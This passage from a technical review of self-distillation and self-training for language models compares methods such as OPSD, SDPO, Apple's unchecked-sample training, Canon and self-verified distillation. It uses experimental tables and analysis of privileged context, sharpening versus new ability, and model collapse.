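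To check this assumption, Shenfeld and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on tool-use problems. It solved 42% of them unaided and 100% when given the demonstrations. With the demonstrations, it also stayed closer to the original model (a KL divergence of 0.68 nats) than a model fine-tuned on them did (1.26 nats). But each demonstration contained the correct tool call, so the perfect score shows that the model can use an answer it is given. The score is weaker evidence that the model's token probabilities will help a student model that isn't given the answer.

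Self-distillation worked well for teaching new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the same model on questions about natural disasters that happened after its pre-training. With ordinary SFT, it answered 80% of direct questions fully correctly and 80% of indirect ones, such as which countries needed international aid that year. With self-distillation, the figures were 89% and 98%.

Self-distillation also helped a reasoning model learn from demonstrations that contained no reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think's accuracy on medical questions was 31.2% before training. SFT lowered it to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7% and made responses only 9% shorter. The gains persisted in pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ attempts solves, up to $k = 128$, which suggests that the model had done more than concentrate probability on answers it already gave.

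The teacher has to be good at learning from its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation was worse than SFT for a 3B model, 4 points better for a 7B model and 7 points better for a 14B model. Self-distillation also took about 2.5 times as much compute as SFT.

### Solutions as privileged context

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to competition mathematics and called it *On-Policy Self-Distillation* (OPSD). The teacher's prompt contains a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, but the teacher only scores the student's response. The researchers kept the teacher's weights fixed, which made training more stable. They also capped the contribution of each vocabulary entry to the loss, because stylistic words would otherwise have outweighed the mathematics.

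The table shows average accuracy on three competitions. Zhao and colleagues report the accuracy of the best checkpoint on each test for GRPO (the reinforcement learning method described earlier) and for the last column.

| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
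| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

OPSD used one response of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. OPSD beat GRPO by a large margin for the smallest model. For the other two, it beat GRPO by less than a point, and only when each test used its best checkpoint.

The two copies also differed in their use of Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Zhao and colleagues turned it on for the teacher, off for the student during training, and on again for the tests. The student could therefore have learned from the teacher's thinking mode as well as from the solution.

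### What the student cannot see

The student has to make its predictions without the context. Under the forward KL divergence, the best it can do is match the teacher's average prediction over all the contexts that fit what it can see:

$$p^*(a \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_c\left[\,p_T(a \mid x, c, y_{<t}) \mid x, y_{<t}\right]$$

Training a model on responses it wrote after seeing the answer repeats the behaviour-cloning problem, in which the teacher has information the learner lacks. Here both are copies of one model, but the teacher has seen the answer that the learner must work out.

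*PAST* (2026) proves that even a perfect teacher can be useless for this reason. Suppose that a response is a string of ten bits and is correct if all ten are the same. A student that picks each bit at random succeeds once in 512 attempts. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's finished response and predicts that bit at every position, so any response the teacher generated would be correct. But the student's last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever bits came before it. The teacher's average prediction is therefore one half for each value, the same as the student's, so the student learns nothing.

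A real training problem usually has one fixed reference solution. The student can reduce its loss by memorising what that solution implies for the problem, but this does not help it solve new problems. The mismatch should therefore do the least harm when the test repeats the training problems, or when the context contains the facts the student is meant to memorise, as in the experiment on natural disasters.

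The student sometimes copies the teacher's references to context that only the teacher saw. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, students occasionally began responses with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes students that referred to "the given solution" when they had seen only the question.

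### The loss of expressed doubt

A model that has been given the answer has little need to write "wait" or try another approach. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how having the answer changes a model's reasoning. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts, and gave the model different amounts of help. They counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

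| Context | Accuracy | Average tokens | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Model's own response after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

To test whether this affects training, they fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written either without help or with the full solution in view. Training on the unaided responses lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on the guided ones lowered it to 20.2%. The guided responses resemble the rewritten answers that Yang and colleagues used successfully with Llama 2. Llama 2 did not produce long reasoning traces, so it probably had less reasoning ability to lose.

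The guided responses were also about six times shorter, so this experiment does not separate the effect of doubt from the effect of length. In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues penalized the ten doubt words during GRPO, even in correct responses. The model's responses became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with self-distillation. Suppressing these words is therefore enough to reduce accuracy, perhaps because the model then stops reasoning too early.

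Kim and colleagues used SDPO, a method that Jonas Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026, for their on-policy experiments. Its teacher is usually given a successful attempt or feedback such as an error message. When Kim and colleagues gave it the full solution instead, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the reasoning trace from the solution made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. Letting the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's made the result worse, because the teacher then grew more confident along with the student.

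*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) separates the effect of giving the teacher privileged context from the effect of on-policy distillation itself. A thinking model improved when it was trained with a larger teacher that had no privileged context, but giving the teacher that context reversed the gain. Self-distillation with full solutions also made five thinking models worse.

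### Narrow and broad training tasks

Hübotter and colleagues reported that self-distillation made responses shorter and more accurate in chemistry and programming. Kim and colleagues suspected that these tasks were too narrow to reveal the damage. The chemistry dataset contains only six main types of question, and the programming experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing.

They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. GRPO's scores on separate test problems rose as the training set grew. Self-distillation lowered these scores most with the smallest sets, and even with about 14,000 problems the model scored lower than before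 training. A model can therefore score well on a narrow training task while losing general ability.

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the programming experiment with half of the problems kept out of training. The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 training steps, in points. The last column uses training problems with new test cases.

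| Model | GRPO, unseen problems | SDPO, unseen problems | SDPO, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

After SDPO, the models wrote programs that usually passed new test cases for the same problem, so they were real solutions. But the models had learned to solve those particular problems and did not improve at programming in general. Their solutions to each problem were also less varied than after GRPO.

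Training Qwen3-8B on one science subject with SDPO lowered its average accuracy outside that subject by 7 to 17 points, whereas training with GRPO raised it by about 1 point. Training on tool use with SDPO, however, slightly improved accuracy in the other domains. The two methods reached about the same average accuracy on the tasks they trained on, 66.1% and 67.0%.

### Does the reference solution matter?

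Adhinarta and colleagues also tested whether OPSD's gains in mathematics came from the solution or from the teacher's thinking mode. They trained students with the correct reference solution, with no solution, or with the solution to a different problem. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the three competitions.

| Teacher's context | Teacher's thinking mode | Tested with thinking on | Tested with thinking off |
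|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| Correct solution | On | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| No solution | On | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Another problem's solution | On | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| Correct solution | Off | 64.6% | 19.5% |
| No solution | Off | 64.5% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | Off | 64.9% | 19.1% |

With thinking on, all six students gained between 1.4 and 2.2 points. This includes the student whose teacher had neither a solution nor thinking mode, and differed from the student in little more than the wording of its prompt. Some of the gain is therefore probably due to choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the tests themselves. With thinking off, only the students of thinking teachers improved. These students had learned to reason at length in their ordinary responses, and often wrote the marker that ends a thinking section when no such section was open.

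Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, reached a similar conclusion while controlling the context more finely. For each of 5,319 problems, they wrote six versions of the reference, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace, all with the same final answer. After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points with no reference, 1.7 with another problem's answer, 2.4 with the full trace and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference was not statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested.

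The gains were largest on problems that the original model had never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time with thinking on. This suggests that training mostly improved the student's access to an ability it already had. References helped a second model, SmolLM3-3B, more, and the full trace added 2 points halfway through training. But by the end, this model scored below its starting point with or without a reference.

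Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that loss of doubt is not the whole explanation. Training made both models worse instead of better when the student wrote its training responses with thinking on. Yet Qwen's teacher lowered the probability of words such as "wait" in both modes, including the one in which training helped. Reducing the weight of those words in the training loss hardly changed how often the student used them. The cause of the reversal remains unclear, because the thinking responses were also much longer and the training loss covered only their opening.

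These results do not cast doubt on Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with new facts, because the original model answered none of the questions in that experiment correctly, and a teacher without the context would not have either.

### The direction of the update

Shenfeld and colleagues' reward argument implies that self-distillation should move the model in the direction that increases its expected reward. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that with an ideal teacher, the two directions would be identical. For a small step of size $\eta$ along a direction $g$, the change in expected reward $J$ is

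$$J(\theta + \eta g) - J(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta J,\, g\rangle$$

so reward rises if the step and the gradient of the reward point in broadly the same direction. The researchers measured this by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. They estimated the reward gradient by running GRPO on problems kept out of training.

For Qwen3-8B in mathematics, the similarity between the updates and the reward gradient was +0.12 for GRPO on the training problems and between −0.16 and −0.17 for all six versions of OPSD. It was also negative for every version of OPSD on the other three Qwen3 models. For Olmo, no method's similarity differed clearly from zero. In programming, SDPO's updates were less aligned with the reward gradient than GRPO's for all three models, but their similarity was clearly negative only for Qwen3-8B.

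The measurement suggests that the teacher is far from ideal, but it does not predict the outcome of training. The reward gradient was for responses with thinking off, and a thinking teacher raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy in that mode from 19.3% to between 33% and 45%, even though the first update was in the wrong direction.

### Choosing what the teacher sees

If the teacher knows too much, giving it less information should help. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes hints as riskier the more they presuppose the solution. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of graded hints, which a large model wrote from each reference solution: a named strategy, a way of framing the problem without naming a method, and the category of problem. None was supposed to give the answer.

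For example, suppose the problem is to find the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5. The second column shows what each hint might contain for this problem, and the others give average accuracy on the same three competitions.

| Teacher's context | Example | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 7 leaves 2, $2^4$ leaves 1, and 4 divides 100, so the remainder is 1 | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
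| Strategy | Use the cycle of powers modulo 5 | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | Ask what determines the remainder of a very large power | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | Number theory, remainders of powers | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer only | 1 | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The full solution worked best for the smallest model, but for the other two, the best hint beat the full solution by about 1.5 points. Hints may work better for the larger models because they reduce the mismatch between the information the teacher has and the information the student has. A student can often infer a problem's category from the question, so a teacher that sees only the category has little information that the student lacks. A small model may need the full solution because it cannot turn a vague hint into useful feedback.

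These differences are small, and each score comes from a single run, using whichever of eight checkpoints did best on that test. Over three runs, the framing and category hints beat the full solution by 0.3 to 1.0 points for the two larger models and made no difference for the smallest. All the teachers had thinking on and all the students had it off, so most of the improvement over the original models may not be due to the hints.

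Other repairs focus on the student's mistakes. The full solution changed the teacher's predictions more than any hint did, but it did not work best for the larger models. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) suggests that it matters where the changes fall. The paper compares 16 kinds of context on tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and finds that useful context has to provide more than a correct solution. Observations from the environment and strategies that address the student's mistakes often helped. One of the paper's measures is whether the context changes the teacher's predictions mainly at the steps the student got wrong, and developers can use it to screen contexts before training.

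A teacher that only scores text may not be able to find those steps. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) points to evidence that finding an error can require written reasoning, and the teacher in OPSD never writes any. It therefore proposes adding a critique to the teacher's context.

*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a reward term to the objective so that the student does not simply match the teacher's probabilities. With this method, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy varied by only 0.4 points depending on whether the teacher saw a full solution, the answer alone, or the answer with unreliable reasoning. The method may tolerate poor context, or the content of the context may contribute little, as in Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments.

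## Can a model improve on its own responses when nobody checks them?

Most of the self-distillation methods above gave the teacher a demonstration or a reference solution, but many problems have neither, and a developer may have only the prompts and the model. Unaltered samples from the model provide no training signal on average, so the signal has to come from changed sampling settings, agreement between samples, or the model's own judgement of its answers.

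### One unchecked sample per problem

*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple, April 2026) tests the simplest version, which changes only the sampling settings. The researchers had six models each write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They removed only empty responses and single-line stubs, and ran none of the programs. They then trained each model on its own solutions with the ordinary SFT loss and tested it on recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6.

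| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Five attempts, before | Five attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

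All six models improved. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained most, and its accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 18.3% to 33.6%.

Better sampling settings might have produced the same gains without training, so the researchers ran the original models at a range of temperatures. The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, and the trained version scored 11.8 points above the best of these results. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the difference was only 1.1 points, so tuning the temperature would have produced about half of the gain from training.

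### How reshaped samples carry a signal

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that no single sampling temperature suits every position in a program. At some positions, which they call *locks*, only one token is right, such as the value that completes a comparison. At others, called *forks*, several tokens can begin good solutions, as on the first line of a function. A low temperature keeps the model accurate at locks but makes it repeat one approach at forks. A high temperature lets it try different approaches at forks but makes it more likely to choose wrong tokens at locks.

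Suppose a model reaches one lock and one fork. At the lock, the right token has probability 0.96 and four wrong tokens have 0.01 each. At the fork, approach A has 0.64, approach B has 0.32, and four useless tokens have 0.01 each. The developer samples at temperature 2, which takes the square root of each probability and rescales, and then applies a top-p cutoff of 0.7. At the lock, the right token now has 0.71, so the cutoff keeps only that token. At the fork, A now has 0.45 and B has 0.32, so the cutoff keeps both.

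The table shows how these probabilities change during training, assuming the trained model matches its samples exactly. The last two columns use the same total heating and the same cutoff.

| Token | Original model | Training samples | First push on the logits | Trained model at temperature 2 | Original model at temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: right token | 0.96 | 1 | +0.04 | 1 | 0.61 |
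| Lock: wrong tokens, total | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Fork: approach A | 0.64 | 0.59 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Fork: approach B | 0.32 | 0.41 | +0.09 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Fork: useless tokens, total | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |

The training signal is the difference between the second and third columns, and it doesn't depend on whether the finished program works. It removes the unlikely tokens at both positions and makes the choice between A and B more even. After training, the developer can raise the temperature to sample more varied tokens at the fork without bringing back the wrong tokens at the lock.

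The loss at each position separates into two parts that match these effects. Let $S$ be the tokens that survive the cutoff and $q$ their probabilities in the training samples. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sum_{v \in S} p_\theta(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in S} q(v)\,\log p_\theta(v \mid S)$$

where $p_\theta(v \mid S)$ is the model's probability for $v$ after rescaling within $S$. The first term falls as probability moves onto the surviving tokens. The second is smallest when the model divides that probability in the same proportions as the samples. At the lock only one token survives, so the second term is zero and only the first has any effect.

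Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After training, the model's most likely tokens held more of the total probability. At a higher temperature, more tokens passed the cutoff than in the original model, and the probability was spread more evenly among them.

In the worked example, though, a developer could get the same result without training by applying the cutoff at temperature 2 and then raising the temperature for only the remaining tokens. Standard software applies the temperature before the cutoff. Because the comparison with the original models covered only standard settings, it shows that training works better than the usual sampling methods, but a decoder that raises the temperature after the cutoff might provide some of the same improvement without training.

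Another experiment is harder to explain in this way. The researchers sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2 with no cutoff. About 62% of the responses contained no usable code, and many drifted into gibberish in several languages. Training on them still raised accuracy to 48.1% at the best combination of checkpoint and temperature. Correct programs can hardly be the main source of that gain. A model that matched the distribution of these samples exactly would behave at temperature $T$ as the original does at $2T$, and changing the original's temperature had raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from ways in which the trained model departs from an exact match, such as changes that carry over from one context to another through shared parameters.

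Repeated passes over the same solutions may also contribute. The instruction-tuned models trained for 2,500 steps of 32 sequences, or at least eight passes over 10,000 solutions, while the thinking models trained for only 300 steps. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, a second pass alone sharpened the model.

### Raw samples in other settings

In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), however, Qwen3-4B became worse at programming after training on its own unfiltered solutions. Lee and Liang sampled these solutions at temperature 0.8. A temperature below 1 makes the likeliest tokens even likelier, so it would not have evened out the probabilities at forks, where a solution could reasonably continue in several ways.

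In *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted Apple's method to five models and several subjects. Only two models improved on MBPP, the set of short programming problems, and only two improved on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5 7B fell from 49% to 28%.

*Self-Policy Distillation* changes the model's internal activity while the model generates responses. It needs a small labelled set, less than 5% of the training data in each subject. For each labelled example, the method computes a loss only on the tokens that decide whether the answer is correct. The gradients of this loss show which directions in the attention layers' key and value vectors affect correctness most. The method keeps only the strongest directions while the model generates one response per prompt. It then restores the model to normal and trains it on the unchecked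 responses with ordinary SFT.

| Target model and test | Before training | Unmodified samples | Apple's method | Self-Policy Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, MBPP | 17.0% | 28.7% | 18.3% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 11.0% | 17.0% | 12.3% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MBPP | 58.5% | 38.7% | 57.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 49.0% | 47.3% | 28.0% | 50.0% |

The new method was the most consistent of the three, but some of these gains may come from changes in the form of the answers. The 0.5B model's programs passed 17.0% of the time, and training on those same programs raised its accuracy to 28.7%. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. A Qwen3-4B instruction model solved 30% of GSM8K's school math problems in these tests, whereas other researchers measured 89% for such a model on harder competition problems. If the original models lost many points for formatting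 or unfinished answers, training could recover those points without improving their reasoning.

### Learning from agreement

When a problem has a short final answer, a developer can compare the answers from several attempts. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method of sampling several solutions and choosing the most common answer, and showed that low agreement can indicate low confidence.

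Voting adds information because many solutions can lead to the same answer. The probability of an answer $a$ is the sum over all of them:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y:\ \text{ans}(y) = a} p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model's most likely solution has probability 0.3 and gives the answer 96, while three other solutions have probability 0.2 each and all give 108. Always choosing the most likely solution yields 96, but a vote over many samples yields 108. Training on the solutions that reach the most common answer can therefore move the model away from its most likely solution, whereas lowering the temperature would only make the model sample that solution more often.

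In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used majority voting to select training data. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, wrote 32 solutions to each question, and the researchers kept every solution that reached the majority answer, right or wrong. On GSM8K, the majority answer was more often right when more solutions agreed on it, so wrong answers contributed relatively few examples. Fine-tuning raised GSM8K accuracy from 74.4% to 82.1%, both measured with majority voting at test time. Later methods used the vote to build preference pairs or as a reward for reinforcement learning. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that all of them need answers that a program can match exactly.

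*Canon* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, July 2026) samples 32 solutions per problem and finds the majority answer. From the solutions that reach it, *Canon* picks the one with the highest average log-probability per token. A frozen copy of the model receives that solution as privileged context and computes token probabilities for all 32 attempts, including those that reach a different answer. The student then trains for one pass to match those probabilities, using a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

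In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on 83 competition problems (AMC) without their answers and was tested on the same 83. Its average accuracy rose from 66.0% to 76.5%. Reinforcement learning with the majority vote as the reward reached 70.3% and took nearly seven times as much computing time. SFT on the same winning solutions reached 67.4%. The model trained on AMC also improved on problems it had not seen, from 32.5% to 39.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 43.9% to 48.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

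To find out what the teacher learns from its context, the researchers varied it and trained on each test's own questions.

| Teacher's context | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Placeholder without content | 66.6% | 44.8% |
| Majority answer only | 69.5% | 47.2% |
| Winning solution to another problem | 69.9% | 47.7% |
| Winning solution | 76.5% | 54.6% |
| Solution checked against the answer key | 76.9% | 62.5% |

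The content of the solution mattered a great deal here but hardly at all in Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments. A difference in the tests could explain this. Adhinarta and colleagues tested their students on new problems, while the students here were tested on their training problems and could benefit from whatever the solutions implied about them. Nobody has run the same comparison of contexts with Canon on unseen problems.

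The gain also depends on how the votes are split. Gkountouras and colleagues pooled 1,493 results from three models and called the most common answer confident if it received at least half of the votes.

| Majority answer | Number of results | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, not confident | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Right, confident | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong, not confident | 338 | +2.6 points |
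| Wrong, confident | 41 | −3.0 points |

The method is most useful when the model usually finds the right answer over many attempts but often misses it in a single attempt. Confident errors were rare on these tests, but they could be frequent on a subject where the model has learned a common misconception, and the vote would not reveal them.

### The model as its own checker

*Self-Verified Distillation* uses the model's own judgements to select solutions, instead of a vote. Lee and Liang had Qwen3 models write eight solutions to each of thousands of problems in mathematics, science and programming. Each model then checked its own solutions in three stages. It first read the solution without the question, inferred what the question was, and compared that with the real one. It then checked the facts and logic, and finally judged whether the answer was correct. Each stage ran five times, and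 a solution entered the training data only if it passed all 15 judgements.

Requiring all 15 judgements to accept a solution turns a weak preference into a strict filter. If the judgements were independent, a solution with a 0.95 probability of passing each one would pass all 15 about 46% of the time, while a solution with a 0.7 probability would do so about 0.5% of the time. But a model's repeated judgements of the same solution are not independent, and if it consistently accepts a mistake, more judgements will not filter that mistake out.

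| Target model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

These changes are in points, averaged over two tests per subject. The 4B model gained 4.9 points in mathematics, instead of 8.4, when a single prompt asking whether the solution was correct replaced the three stages. This result and the harm from unfiltered code suggest that the model's judgements contain information that its sampling probabilities do not.

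Training mostly makes that information available with fewer calls to the model. Using the same checks at test time, with up to 168 calls per problem, raised the 4B model's score on the 2026 AIME from 59.3% to 68.0%. The trained model scored 69.3% with a single call. Labels still had some influence on the results, because Lee and Liang used validation tests with known answers to choose which checkpoint to report.

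### New ability or greater reliability?

A higher score on one attempt has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or sharpening may have made it more reliable at finding solutions that it previously reached only occasionally. Researchers usually try to tell the two apart with pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

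Sharpening raises $p$ where the model was already fairly reliable but may lower it elsewhere, so the original model can catch up or move ahead as $k$ grows. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found this crossover when Qwen3-4B learned to write short text-editing programs from its own verified solutions. In all four training runs, the trained model did better with eight attempts, but the original did better with 64. According to Strozzi, Yang Yue and colleagues found the same pattern after reinforcement learning, while a team led by Mingjie Liu reported that a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning solved problems the original never did.

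The chemistry experiment described earlier had a similar result. After distilling Kimi K3 into Qwen3-8B, Aneesh and colleagues trained the model further on its own reasoning, using the recorded products to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on a single sample rose by about 13 points, but the share of reactions solved in at least one of nine samples rose by only about 4. In 8 of the 10 largest reaction classes, a vote over nine samples from the model before self-training was at least as accurate as a single sample afterwards. The 27B model did not measurably improve with the same procedure, probably because it already answered 86% of the training samples correctly. Because the answers were checked, the small rise in reactions solved at least once was not due to errors in the training data.

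Pass@k rose for both Apple's method and Canon, which seems to contradict this. The meaning of such a rise depends on how many samples it is based on.

| Success rate per attempt | Solved in 5 attempts | Solved in 32 attempts | Solved in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 15% | 47% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 27% | 72% |
| 5% | 23% | 81% | 99.9% |

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has an almost three in four chance of failing 32 times in a row. If training raises the rate to 5%, the problem will probably look newly solvable, although the original model could already solve it occasionally. In principle, a language model sampled without a cutoff gives every possible response some probability, so a report that it never solves a problem can only mean that it didn't solve it within the number of samples taken.

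Chance alone can also produce apparent new abilities. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested Qwen3-8B twice on 60 AIME problems, with no training in between and 128 attempts per problem each time. In the first test, the model failed every attempt on 25 problems. In the second, it solved 7 of those 25, each exactly once. The usual criterion would count those 7 problems, 28% of the ones it had failed, as newly solvable.

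The researchers pooled 11 tests of the untrained model, giving 1,408 attempts per problem, and asked whether each trained model did better than the pool by more than chance would explain. The untrained model succeeded at most five times on 22 of the problems. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-8B, each on about the same number of responses to problems from one shared source.

| Training responses | Change in AIME accuracy | Rarely solved problems improved, of 22 |
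|---|---|---|
| Own, majority answer | −1.5 to +3.3 points | 0 to 2 |
| Own, correct answer | +1.8 points | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, correct answer | +13.0 to +15.8 points | 8 to 11 |

The ranges cover three training runs, and the middle row is a single run. Reinforcement learning with the vote as its reward improved results on only one of the 22 problems, and in all three of its runs the model eventually began repeating itself endlessly. The outside teacher's advantage on rarely solved problems was also larger than its general advantage would predict.

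This is the most carefully controlled evidence that self-training mainly sharpens, but it is limited. Of the 10 problems that the untrained model never solved, the teacher's runs together improved 5 and the self-training runs together improved 2, which is not a significant difference. The test would also usually miss a rise in success rate from zero to 1%, since it had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.4%. Training was short, with three rounds of 256 problems, and used LoRA.

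In the same study, training on the model's own correct answers raised average accuracy by 5.6 points on 1,163 mathematics problems of medium difficulty, but the trained model usually failed 106 problems that it had usually solved before. Repeated tests of the untrained model showed about 8 such changes.

Apple reports results for at most five attempts per problem. The trained models solved many more problems with five attempts than with one, so they had not settled on a single solution per problem. But five attempts are too few to show much about reach, since a crossover like Strozzi's would appear only at larger $k$. Training on truncated samples also lowers the probability of the tokens that the cutoff removed, which could make the model lose some rare solutions.

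In Canon, the share of problems solved in 32 attempts rose from 85.5% to 90.4% on AMC, from 56.7% to 66.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME. These gains amount to four, three and five problems, all of which the model had trained on. There was no gain on GPQA. In a fresh set of 64 samples, the trained model stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts $k$, so luck probably doesn't explain the gains. A rise in success rates from 1% to 5% could still explain them.

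Gkountouras and colleagues also argue that sharpening cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one. The majority vote improved on all three competitions and on GPQA, which rules out simple concentration on each problem's most common answer, though the net improvement on each competition was only one or two problems. When they trained on a separate pool of 339 problems and tested on the 2024 AIME, single-sample accuracy rose from 32.5% to 41.7% but the majority vote became less accurate, which is closer to what sharpening would produce.

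Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, had Qwen3.5-4B attempt software repairs, read the test feedback and explain what had happened, and then trained it only on the explanations. On two repairs that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 1.75% and 3.29% after 40 updates. But a model that already had those success rates would have a 32% and a 12% chance, respectively, of failing 64 times in a row. Testing whether the training added the ability would require several hundred attempts at each repair by the original model.

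## What happens when self-training is repeated, and does filtering help?

After one round of self-training, a developer can have the model answer the same prompts again and train it on the new answers. The second round builds on the first round's changes, including its mistakes. *Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy that can build up over many rounds, even when no single round does much harm.

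### How a rare answer disappears

Suppose a model gives a common answer 90% of the time and a rare but valid one 10% of the time. A developer draws ten responses and trains a new model that reproduces their frequencies exactly. If two of the ten contain the rare answer, its probability rises to 20%. If none do, the new model never gives the rare answer, and neither does any later model trained only on its responses. The chance of losing the rare answer in the first round is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

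Over four rounds, the number of rare answers might be 1, 2, 1 and 0, and it then stays at 0. The overall chance of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that lead to it.

| Rounds | Chance that the rare answer has vanished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 60% |
| No limit | 90% |

In the remaining 10% of cases, the rare answer eventually replaces the common one. Averaged over many runs, the rare answer's share stays at 10% in every round, which matches the zero average gradient for unaltered samples. Each individual run, however, ends with a single answer. Larger samples slow the process. With 100 responses per round, the chance of losing the rare answer in the first round is about 1 in 38,000, but an answer with a probability of 1% would still be lost in that round 37% of the time.

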